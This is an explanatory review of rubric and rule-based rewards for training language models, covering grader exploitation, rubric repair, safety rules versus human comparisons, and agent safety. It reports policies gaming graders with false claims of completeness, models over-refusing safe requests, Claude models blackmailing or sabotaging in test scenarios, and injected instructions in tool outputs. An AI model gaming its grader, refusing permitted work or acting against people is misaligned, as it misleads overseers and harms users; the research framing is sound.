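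Testing the grader before training gave little warning of this. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria it checked in the untrained policy's answers, but training then favoured answers it misgraded. The exploitation rate may have risen partly because errors make up a larger share of new credits once genuine improvements run out, but that would not explain why the reference score fell.

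The team sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of mistake, each accounting for roughly a third. One criterion from the medical rubrics can illustrate them all. It requires an answer to say that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. (The faulty answers here are invented.)

| Mistake | What the answer says | Why the grader should reject it |
|---|---|---|
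| Accepting part of a requirement | Plasma volume grows more than red cell mass | It never mentions dilution |
| Treating something implied as stated | Haemoglobin levels often drop in a healthy pregnancy | The reader has to infer the cause |
| Matching too loosely | Blood volume rises in pregnancy | It covers the right topic but makes a different claim |

The grading instructions already required an answer to meet every part of a criterion to get credit, so clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent wrong credits. The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made each type of mistake in nearly the same proportions. These mistakes therefore seem to be common among language models that check rubrics. However, other language models sorted the mistakes into types, which may have made the two graders look more alike than they were.

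*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder form of grader failure. One science prompt asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. The policy's answer claimed to contain a full derivation, to be "at least 7000 words long" and to meet the rubric criteria. The grader, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks for these claims. By step 600, 75.2% of the policy's answers contained similar claims. When the same grader marked those answers again with an instruction to ignore unsupported claims, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

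Another policy trained with the same grader and rubrics showed almost none of this behaviour, and its score barely changed after the same check (from 0.894 to 0.889). Before this training, the policy that learned to make false claims had imitated complete answers by a larger model, which was shown the rubric and told to maximise the score. The other policy had written its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next word. Removing the instruction to maximise the score did not fix the problem, because the policy then wrote outlines that earned credit without the content. The damage from a weak grader therefore depends partly on what the policy learned beforehand.

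In both studies, the evidence for a grader's errors comes from another model's judgments. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead plant known biases in the grader. Their training environment reliably reproduces reward hacking and shows when it begins. This is good evidence that the divergence between scores can come from real grader errors, not just from disagreement between models.

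### A warning sign that needs no judge

The exploitation rate requires three expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten answers per prompt, and calculate how likely the same policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric in view:

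gap = average of [ log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric ]

The log-probabilities are averages per token (a word or part of a word), so long answers do not dominate. If they average −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without having the rubric in its prompt.

The comparison is informative because the policy does well when it can read the criteria. The untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the reference judges when it had the rubric, but without the rubric it never scored above 0.38 at any point in training with the weak grader. In all four runs, the gap correlated with the reference score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it, so a developer could use the gap's peak to decide when to stop training. But the gap can't reveal a missing criterion,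 because it is measured against an answer written to satisfy the rubric.

### When the grader is right but the rubric is incomplete

A strong grader reduced grader failure, but the answers still got worse in other ways. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three reference judges preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it.

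The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The answers also became much longer. All four trained policies lost to the base model on overall quality. The science policy trained with the strong grader came closest, winning 37.6% of the time.

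Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on rewarding what an answer includes and too little on penalising its faults. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a feature of style. Only 8.6% penalised faults, such as false or forbidden content. This imbalance is understandable, because it is much easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead.

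The policy improved on the inclusion criteria, which carried most of the weight, from satisfying 27.6% of them to 42.5%. Its success on criteria about faults slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest improvement was on criteria about safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can satisfy many of these criteria by adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. All the runs used rubrics from the same collection, and none changed the balance between inclusion and faults. A direct test would train a second policy with more weight on faults and see whether quality held up. The correlations are also weak. When the policy met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (a correlation of −0.01).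 The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis on HealthBench, but the result doesn't settle the matter either. Overall quality on HealthBench's prompts fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 before. They consider this consistent with the better balance of HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on faults. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who rated overall quality did not see them, so their balance can't explain the smaller drop.

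### How reliable are the reference judges?

The reference judges are also language models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked them against about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts and a similar number by science experts, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and failures equally. The judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it agreed with experts about as well as the reference judges did.

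That makes the 15–21% exploitation rate under the strong grader hard to interpret, because much of it could be ordinary disagreement between equally reliable models. The rise from 39% to 65% under the weak grader is stronger evidence of exploitation, because a constant level of disagreement would not explain an increase during training.

The measured rate of exploitable rubrics can depend heavily on how exploits are verified. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model-written rubrics reward honest answers over answers designed to exploit them. On 45 cases chosen as a stress test, even the best rubric-writing model produced an exploitable rubric at least 36% of the time. The team then changed only the configuration of the system that verified the exploits, keeping one model's rubrics, the exploiting answers and their scores fixed. The measured rate was 33.3%,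 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the configuration.

The judges without a rubric also had written criteria. Their instructions listed five qualities to rate and said that an answer with many items and several errors should score below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the base model. Blind comparisons by doctors would be more convincing than the 78.4% figure. The study had only one training run for each combination of grader and field.

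### Dropping criteria at random

One response to these problems is to make the rubric less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three. If a policy opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized", the summary can raise the policy's reward only on the steps that keep that criterion. The same remaining criteria apply to all answers to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable.

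On average, this changes nothing about which answers training favours. It adds noise, and it adds more noise when an answer's advantage rests on a single criterion. If f is the share of criteria dropped, wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is how far the answer's verdict on that criterion is above or below the average for the prompt, the variance of the answer's advantage is

f (1 − f) Σ wₖ² δₖ²

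Suppose f is 0.5 and two answers each score 4 points above average. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, so the variance of that lead is 0.25 × 16, or 4. The second leads by 1 point on each of four criteria, so the variance is 0.25 × 4, or 1. The model should therefore learn the narrow trick less reliably than the broad improvement. The team offers this as an intuition and does not claim to have shown that it explains the results.

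GPT-4o-mini graded the policies during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as a stronger judge. The table gives the stronger judge's scores, in per cent, without dropout and with about half the criteria dropped. The late average covers steps 400 to 600. The medical test is HealthBench-Hard, and the science test is ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics.

| Policy size and field | Peak, without → with dropout | Late average, without → with dropout |
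|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 31.2 → 31.5 | 28.2 → 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 → 69.8 | 50.4 → 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 27.9 → 28.8 | 23.2 → 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 → 63.4 | 41.6 → 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 19.8 → 19.8 | 16.3 → 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 → 52.3 | 34.4 → 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The largest science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who stopped the run without dropout at its peak would have had a policy scoring 67.5, well above dropout's late average of 57.4. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop training.

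Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which makes dropping criteria independently less effective. If three criteria are near-copies and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the system removes all three only about 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, which raises the figure to 50%. This grouping further improved the stronger judge's scores in both fields and at every policy size. By contrast, POW3R, an existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differ most, averaged 27.0 in medicine late in training, compared with 28.2 for the unmodified rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

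Dropout cannot make up for a quality missing from the full rubric, because every random selection of criteria will lack it too. The stronger judge in these tests also used rubrics, so the scores provide little evidence about faults that no rubric covers.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can look for gaps in a rubric before a policy learns to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. The rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

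The RubricArmor system has a language model write an answer that should satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious defect. The grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and important. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the defective answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

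The repaired rubrics identified the preferred answer in 77.09% of comparisons, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 73.97% for rubrics from the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible weaknesses instead of writing out defective answers. The gain came from better criteria rather than longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 in one test.

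Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, though often by small margins. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score was 33.6, compared with 32.4 for the best competitor and 28.9 before training. The team did not track a stronger judge's score during training, so the experiment shows that the rubrics are better but does not directly show that they resist hacking. The method also relies on a model to recognise defects, so it will miss a false statement that both the attacker and the judge classify as true.

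### Adding criteria during training

Even a well-tested rubric can miss faults that appear only as the policy changes. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a language model compares pairs of answers during training and turns the differences it finds into new criteria. In the main experiment, o3-mini used eight comparisons at a time while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with GRPO on general and expert prompts.

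On both the general and the expert test sets, both versions of the method beat training on fixed, human-written rubrics and beat a grader that simply rated each answer. The test rubrics contained none of the new criteria, so the policies did not win merely because the tests rewarded those criteria. Dynalize also generates criteria in response to a policy's recent answers, but it uses them to correct a preference-trained score, while this method uses the rubric as the main reward.

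In this method, a language model makes the comparisons instead of people. The comparisons can add a requirement that the rubric's original author overlooked, but they don't by themselves bring in human judgement about what makes one answer better.

### Training the grader on preferences

Preference labels can supply that judgement. Developers can use them to teach a model which criteria to write and how strictly to apply them, then have that model score the policy's answers one at a time. This is another way to combine the two signals, without adding a preference score to a rubric score.

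*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to score answers by combining general criteria with criteria for the particular prompt and answer. The training data contains no correct scores, only pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. The model grades both answers several times. Each grading of the preferred answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average score, and a slightly larger reward if it is more than 2 points above. If the rejected answer averages 6, a grading that gives the preferred answer 9 earns 1.4, one that gives it 7 earns 1.2, and one that gives it 5 earns nothing. Gradings of the rejected answer earn rewards in the same way for scores below the preferred answer's average.

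The team also trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models on the same data, starting from the same language models. The results on two reward-model benchmarks point in opposite directions:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| 8 billion, Bradley–Terry | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| 8 billion, PaTaRM | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| 14 billion parameters, before training | 81.9 | 73.2 |
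| 14 billion, Bradley–Terry | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| 14 billion, PaTaRM | 87.2 | 80.3 |

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognise better content when the worse answer has the more appealing style, so the pattern suggests that explicit criteria helped the model judge content separately from style. Across both model sizes and benchmarks, PaTaRM improved on the untrained models by a relative average of 8.7%.

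Training with PaTaRM also raised policies' scores on IFEval and InFoBench by an average of 13.6% relative to the starting policies, though most of the gain came from one weak policy. On IFEval, the Qwen2.5-7B base model rose from 40.1 to 49.2 with PaTaRM and to 46.7 with an older Skywork reward model. The much stronger Qwen3-14B reached 90.9 with PaTaRM and 89.8 with Skywork. The test did not include the Bradley–Terry models trained on matching data, so some of the gap between PaTaRM and Skywork could come from differences in their data and starting models.

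PaTaRM can write different criteria for two answers to the same prompt, so it may hold them to different standards. In *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), the grader writes its criteria from the prompt alone and uses the same list for every answer. Training rewards the criteria and the gradings separately. The reward for a set of criteria is the proportion of comparisons in which the preferred answer outscores the rejected one. If two gradings give the preferred answer 8 and 7, and two give the rejected answer 7.5 and 6, the preferred answer wins three of the four comparisons and the criteria earn 0.75.

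With about 5,700 preference pairs, this produced a 4-billion-parameter grader. Qwen3-8B scored 66.5 on Arena-Hard before training with this grader and 77.6 after. It reached only 72.1 when trained with a version that wrote separate criteria for each answer, and 74.7 with CompassJudger, an existing grader eight times as large. Sharing the criteria seems to account for a good part of the gain. The team did not compare the grader with an ordinary preference-trained reward model in policy training.

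The design also lets the grader adjust the total, after scoring each criterion, for something the rubric does not cover. This restores some of the overall judgement that a preference-trained model provides, but an adjusted score cannot be traced entirely to written criteria.

Preference labels can also help to shorten a rubric. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a few criteria from each rubric in an existing dataset changed a reward model's accuracy by at most 0.42 points. Its method identifies specific differences between the preferred and rejected answers and writes a few criteria to explain them. With a rubric writer trained on 3,000 examples, an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8% over three benchmarks, compared with 79.9% for the older Skywork model. But the rubric writer needs both answers, so the method suits comparisons better than scoring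 a single answer.

None of these preference-based methods has been tested in a long run with independent judges checking the credits, which is how the weak grader in medicine was exposed. Hu and colleagues trained their policy for 250 steps, and it improved steadily. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, HealthBench scores also improved for the first 200 steps. Step counts from different set-ups are not strictly comparable, but a 250-step run may end before the decline begins.

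## Safety: written rules compared with human comparisons

A company that deploys a chatbot usually has a written policy on what the chatbot may and may not do, so the safety criteria often exist before training begins. Training on human comparisons adds a step, because annotators must learn the policy, apply it to each set of replies and use their own judgement where it has gaps. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators who ranked replies to requests about self-harm favoured those with the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help someone in another country.

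*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* still seems to be the most direct comparison of the two approaches. In 2024, Mu, Helyar and colleagues trained one policy on human safety comparisons and another on written rules added to a preference-trained reward model. Their largest policies were about the size of GPT-4, so their results are from an earlier generation of models.

### From written policies to a reward

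The rules come from a content policy and a behaviour policy. The content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy gives each category one of three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used for self-harm, also acknowledges the user's feelings and encourages them to seek help. The third type, compliance, applies to everything else, including many requests that only touch on harmful material, such as a request to classify a hateful post.

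The team broke these ideal responses down into 21 yes-or-no propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. The system combines these estimates into probabilities for five classes: ideal, acceptable but imperfect in style, unacceptable, illogical and disallowed. Both sets of probabilities serve as features φ in a weighted sum:

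total reward = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here r is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, with no unsafe requests in the data. That score could not separate good refusals from bad ones, or either from disallowed content, so the safety ranking had to come entirely from the rules.

To fit the weights w, the team needed answers whose correct order it already knew. It had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the disallowed content. The weights then minimise a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which one answer should rank above the other:

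loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. The preference scores below are invented, and the class weights (1 for ideal, −⅓ for unacceptable and −1 for disallowed) come from a hand-set version that the team also tried. For simplicity, the grader assigns each class with probability 1, and only the classes count.

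| Answer | Preference score | Class | Total with these weights | Total with weights tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief apology and refusal | 0.2 | ideal | 1.20 | 3.20 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.8 | unacceptable | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| The instructions | 1.5 | disallowed | 0.50 | −1.50 |

The preference score alone ranks the three answers in exactly the wrong order. The first set of weights ranks the ideal refusal first but still scores the instructions slightly above the scolding refusal, which gives that pair a loss of 1.03. Tripling the weights makes every gap exceed 1 point and brings the loss to zero, so there is no reason to raise the weights further.

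Fitting the weights this way also accounts for the arbitrary scale of preference-trained scores. Fixed rule weights might be too weak for one reward model and too strong for another, but fitted weights adjust to the reward model used in training. The fit takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough. For the main human labelling, the researchers marked 518 answers themselves and used them to tune the grader's instructions.

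### Fewer unsafe answers or fewer refusals

For the rival policy, annotators who had labelled similar prompts for months rated four answers per prompt from 1 to 7, following detailed guidelines. The team added these ratings, as comparisons, to the helpfulness data and trained a new reward model. Members of the research team then judged answers from three large policies without knowing which policy had written each one:

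| Training data for the reward | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety comparisons added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules had the highest F1, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, but human comparisons gave the fewest unsafe answers. Three automatic classifiers produced the same safety ranking on 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations. One of them, Llama Guard 2, classified 98.8% of answers as safe after training on human comparisons, 95.2% with rules and 85.7% with helpfulness data only.

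Which policy is better depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than an unnecessary refusal. F1 weights the two percentages equally. Switching from rules to human comparisons removes 2.7 points of unsafe answers and adds 12.3 points of over-refusal, so human comparisons are better if a point of unsafe answers is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of over-refusal. In the team's larger automated test, the break-even ratio was about 2. At either ratio, human comparisons would suit a developer worried about help with weapons, but probably not one whose worst case is a rude joke.

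The over-refusal rate also depends on the prompts. The policy trained on human comparisons refused only 4.5% of the prompts in XSTest, a public set of safe questions that sound dangerous (such as how to kill a Python process). XSTest supplied 198 of the 283 safe prompts in the human evaluation, so most of its over-refusals probably came from the other 85. These were real requests that a safety filter had flagged but the evaluators considered acceptable, and they are harder to tell apart from unsafe requests.

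### How 1% of the data taught a model to refuse everything

The human-comparison policy in that table was the team's second attempt. The first refused every safe request in the evaluation and so got a perfect safety score. About 1% of the reward model's training data was human safety labels, and the rest was helpfulness comparisons.

Mu and colleagues traced the fault to the answers that annotators had compared. A good refusal ranked first for prompts that called for one. Refusals should have ranked low for safe prompts, but only a third of those prompts had a refusal among their four answers. Refusals therefore appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. If each example gave one comparison, a Bradley–Terry model whose only input was whether an answer was a refusal would fit the data best by scoring refusals log 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than other answers.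 The real reward model also took the prompt as input, but it still scored refusals of safe requests almost as high as helpful answers.

The result would have been the same even if every label had been correct. The instructions asked annotators to collect diverse answers but didn't say how often the answers to a safe prompt should include a refusal. To fix the data, the team replaced one of the poorer answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, then retrained the reward model.

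*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found a similar effect for stylistic features such as length and jargon. On average, these features correlated at 0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and at −0.12 with people's choices. Training had turned small imbalances in the data into strong preferences in the models.

Developers can avoid this fault once they know about it. Nvidia's recipe for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) pairs a helpful answer to each safe prompt with a refusal and labels the refusal as rejected. This fixes the problem for refusals, but the same problem can arise with any behaviour that annotators rarely see where it is inappropriate. A rule such as "does not refuse a safe request" needs no such examples in the reward model's data, because it penalises the policy for each refusal of a safe request during training.

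However, rules depend on each request being labelled correctly. An automatic classifier labelled the training prompts, and people disagreed with it on 15% of those it marked for compliance and 10% of those it marked for hard refusal. Where the label is wrong, even a perfectly accurate grader will enforce the wrong behaviour.

### Which parts of the reward mattered

The team tested variations on smaller policies, trained with about 0.5% of the compute used for the large ones. The paper's appendix gives the results, but in most rows the figures for unsafe answers and over-refusals appear to be swapped. As printed, they would make the policy trained on human comparisons the least likely to over-refuse, which contradicts the main text. The two rows for outdated safety data already match the main text. The table below assigns the figures in every row to match the main text.

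| Reward | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Human safety comparisons | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Human safety comparisons, cut to 518 answers | 94.9% | 71.5% |
| Outdated safety comparisons | 96.8% | 80.1% |
| Helpfulness comparisons + rules | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Human safety comparisons + rules | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| Outdated safety comparisons + rules | 97.9% | 90.8% |
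| Rules alone on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Helpfulness comparisons + rules with large hand-set weights | 98.6% | 87.7% |

Adding rules to an over-cautious reward model corrected most of its over-refusal. With the model trained on human safety comparisons, refusals of safe requests fell from 24.7% to 8.3%, though unsafe answers rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. With the outdated model, both kinds of error became less common. A developer who already has a reward model trained on flawed safety data may therefore be able to keep it. Large hand-set weights also produced a policy nearly as safe as the one trained on human comparisons, with half as many over-refusals. Some of the apparent safety advantage of human comparisons therefore came from how each reward balanced unsafe answers against over-refusals.

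The preference score contributed little on safety prompts. Without it, the policy was about equally safe, and its refusal rate on safe requests rose by 2.4 percentage points, not much more than the statistical error. The preference-trained model still scored responses to other prompts, so this result doesn't show that rules could replace it for ordinary helpfulness.

The choice of grader mattered more. The smallest grader judged 44% of propositions correctly, and the largest 94%. With the smallest, the combined reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on safe prompts, but in 5% on prompts that called for a hard refusal. As a result, policies trained with small graders stayed safe but refused too many safe prompts. Even the largest grader was least accurate (83%) on whether an answer fully met the request, which preference-trained models are better placed to judge.

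The 518-answer test checked whether human comparisons would work with as few labels as the rules needed. The resulting policy refused 28.5% of safe requests, compared with 6.3% for the policy trained with rules. Mu and colleagues describe it as only slightly worse on both measures, which doesn't fit these figures well, and they note that different people labelled the two sets. The rules also relied on thousands of model-written answers, so they reduced the need for human labelling but not for data.

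Some of the improvement came from imitation. Before reinforcement learning, the rule-trained policy was trained to imitate the ideal answers that a model had written for the weight fitting. A policy that imitated the same answers but was then trained on the helpfulness score alone reached 89.2% on safety, accounting for nearly half of the gain from 84.9% to 94.5%. The human-comparison policy had imitated different answers, so the study compares two complete training recipes rather than the two rewards alone.

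### Judging the answer instead of the request

Deciding in advance whether to refuse a request works poorly when the same information has both harmless and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse unsafe requests. When a user asked for the current, wiring and battery needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, o3 gave full details. It refused to give the same information when the request sounded slightly more suspicious.

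OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5, scores the safety and helpfulness of the answer. The safety score s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor violations. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. It can be high because the answer does what the user asked, or because it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives. The reward is the product:

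reward = h × s

With invented scores for four answers to the pyrotechnics question, this gives:

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact currents, wiring and battery | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that points to licensed training and manufacturers' data | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Mostly general advice, with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

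A bare refusal gets almost no reward, so training pushes the policy toward the most useful answer that the rules allow. An answer with a severe violation scores low however helpful it is. But because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness can make up for a minor violation, and in this example the answer with a minor violation scores slightly higher than the fully compliant refusal.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model that differed only in safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the new version was safer than the refusal-trained one when intent was unclear and about as safe when requests were clearly benign or malicious. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. A bare refusal received the lowest mark by definition, which favours the new method, so the human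 evaluation is more convincing. Three to five outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's content policy, compared the two versions' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found the new version's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

The new version's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. The reviewers rated a third fewer of its answers as clearly unsafe. A pass-or-fail rule doesn't encourage less harmful unsafe answers, because it penalises a vague hint and a full set of instructions equally.

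The experiment shows that much of the over-refusal people blame on rules comes from asking for a yes-or-no decision about the request. It doesn't compare rules with human comparisons, because both versions learned from written content policies. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift in safety training from bare refusals to explanations and safe alternatives. Other recent rewards use separate rules for different kinds of request. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) modelled its reward on Mu and colleagues' rules and gives an extra point for answering a sensitive request instead of over-refusing. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) prioritizes safety on harmful prompts but also considers helpfulness and honesty on benign ones.

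### Two comparisons with AI agents

An AI agent can cause harm by deleting files or sending data, even if its final message looks harmless. Two 2026 studies compared rewards for agents that use software tools, and their results seem at first to favour opposite approaches.

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, found that a detailed rubric worked best. For each task, a language model wrote yes-or-no criteria about which tools the agent used, what it entered into them, what it told the user and whether it finished legitimate work. Programs checked all of these criteria except whether the agent had refused, which a language model judged. The alternatives were a coarse rule (refuse harmful requests, use tools for the rest), a safety classifier with a pass-or-fail verdict, and DPO. The risk score averages four safety tests, and the last column is accuracy on ordinary tool use:

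| Reward for Qwen3-8B | Average risk | Tool-use accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| Coarse rule | 24.2% | 80.8% |
| Safety classifier | 26.0% | 79.2% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 37.6% | 60.7% |
| Detailed rubric | 15.9% | 79.5% |

The rubric's lead over the coarse rule shrank to 1.6 points with a 14-billion-parameter policy. With a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training on the coarse rule or the classifier left the policy unable to use tools, while training on the rubric reduced risk from 37.1% to 28.2%. The DPO result provides little evidence about human preferences, because the pairs were labelled using the same rubric. It compares applying criteria during training with converting them into comparisons beforehand, and suggests that a fixed set of comparisons becomes outdated as an agent changes.

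In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) got better results from comparing attempts at a task than from labelling each attempt separately. In the comparison version, a language model looked at every pair among four attempts and chose the safer and more appropriate one. Each attempt earned 1 point per win and half a point per tie, for a maximum of 3. In the labelling version, the same kind of judge labelled each attempt "appropriate" or "inappropriate" on its own.

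Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of harmful tasks when trained with comparisons and 79% when trained with separate labels. Attacks that hid instructions in a tool's output succeeded 33% of the time with comparisons and 44% with separate labels. Agarwal and colleagues then repeated the comparison-based training six times, and the refusal rate ranged from 75% to 94%, so the 8-point difference could easily be chance. The differences in hidden attacks and in the quality of work on harmless tasks were too large to be explained by chance, although the version with separate labels was run only once.

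The finer signal beat the coarser one in both studies, so their results conflict less than they seem to. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so if all four attempts get the label "inappropriate", the policy learns nothing from them. Comparisons or a rubric with many criteria can still separate the four. Neither study used human comparisons, so they don't confirm or overturn the 2024 result.

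### Cases that the rules did not anticipate

Critics object that a list of rules covers only the situations its writers thought of. Mu and colleagues' rules covered four content areas, and a prompt outside those areas would get only a helpfulness score. Loye and colleagues likewise warn that their agents may fail against attacks outside the categories used in training.

Anthropic has largely accepted this objection. Its earlier constitution for its Claude models was a list of separate principles. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), explains why Anthropic wants the model to behave in certain ways and generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It warns that a narrow rule can teach a broader lesson than intended. For example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that isn't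 in the person's interest, might come to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. OpenAI's 2024 rules required such a recommendation in every soft refusal. That is easier to defend for requests about self-harm than for emotional conversations in general, but a grader can't tell whether a rule is teaching the broader lesson.

Askell and colleagues still keep seven firm rules, which they call hard constraints, including one against giving serious help to people who want to make weapons capable of mass casualties. They think firm rules make the most sense when mistakes are so costly that predictability matters most, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. The constraints rule out certain actions whatever the benefits, and Askell and colleagues accept that this will occasionally give the wrong result.

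Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses. The constitution therefore influences training partly through comparisons, as the principles in Constitutional AI did, and is not itself a reward function.

Some evidence suggests that explaining reasons helps in unfamiliar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

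A much smaller dataset worked even better, although it contained no such scenarios. It consisted of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and Claude gave careful answers based on the constitution. The misbehaviour rate fell to around 1%, compared with 19% when the team left out the step in which Claude revised its answers to fit the constitution. The team trained the model to imitate answers and did not compare rewards, but the results support the view that principles with reasons can apply to cases that a list of examples doesn't cover.

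In the same study, Kutasov and colleagues also used the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training to select the good examples, and this worked even worse than selection by a language model with written instructions. The result is evidence against the idea that preference-trained models handle unforeseen cases better than rules. The researchers think the preference model had not learned what appropriate behaviour looks like in these scenarios. Most of Claude's safety training at the time was ordinary chat without tools. A preference-trained model may be able to judge a new situation without a written rule, but nobody can be sure it will judge correctly.

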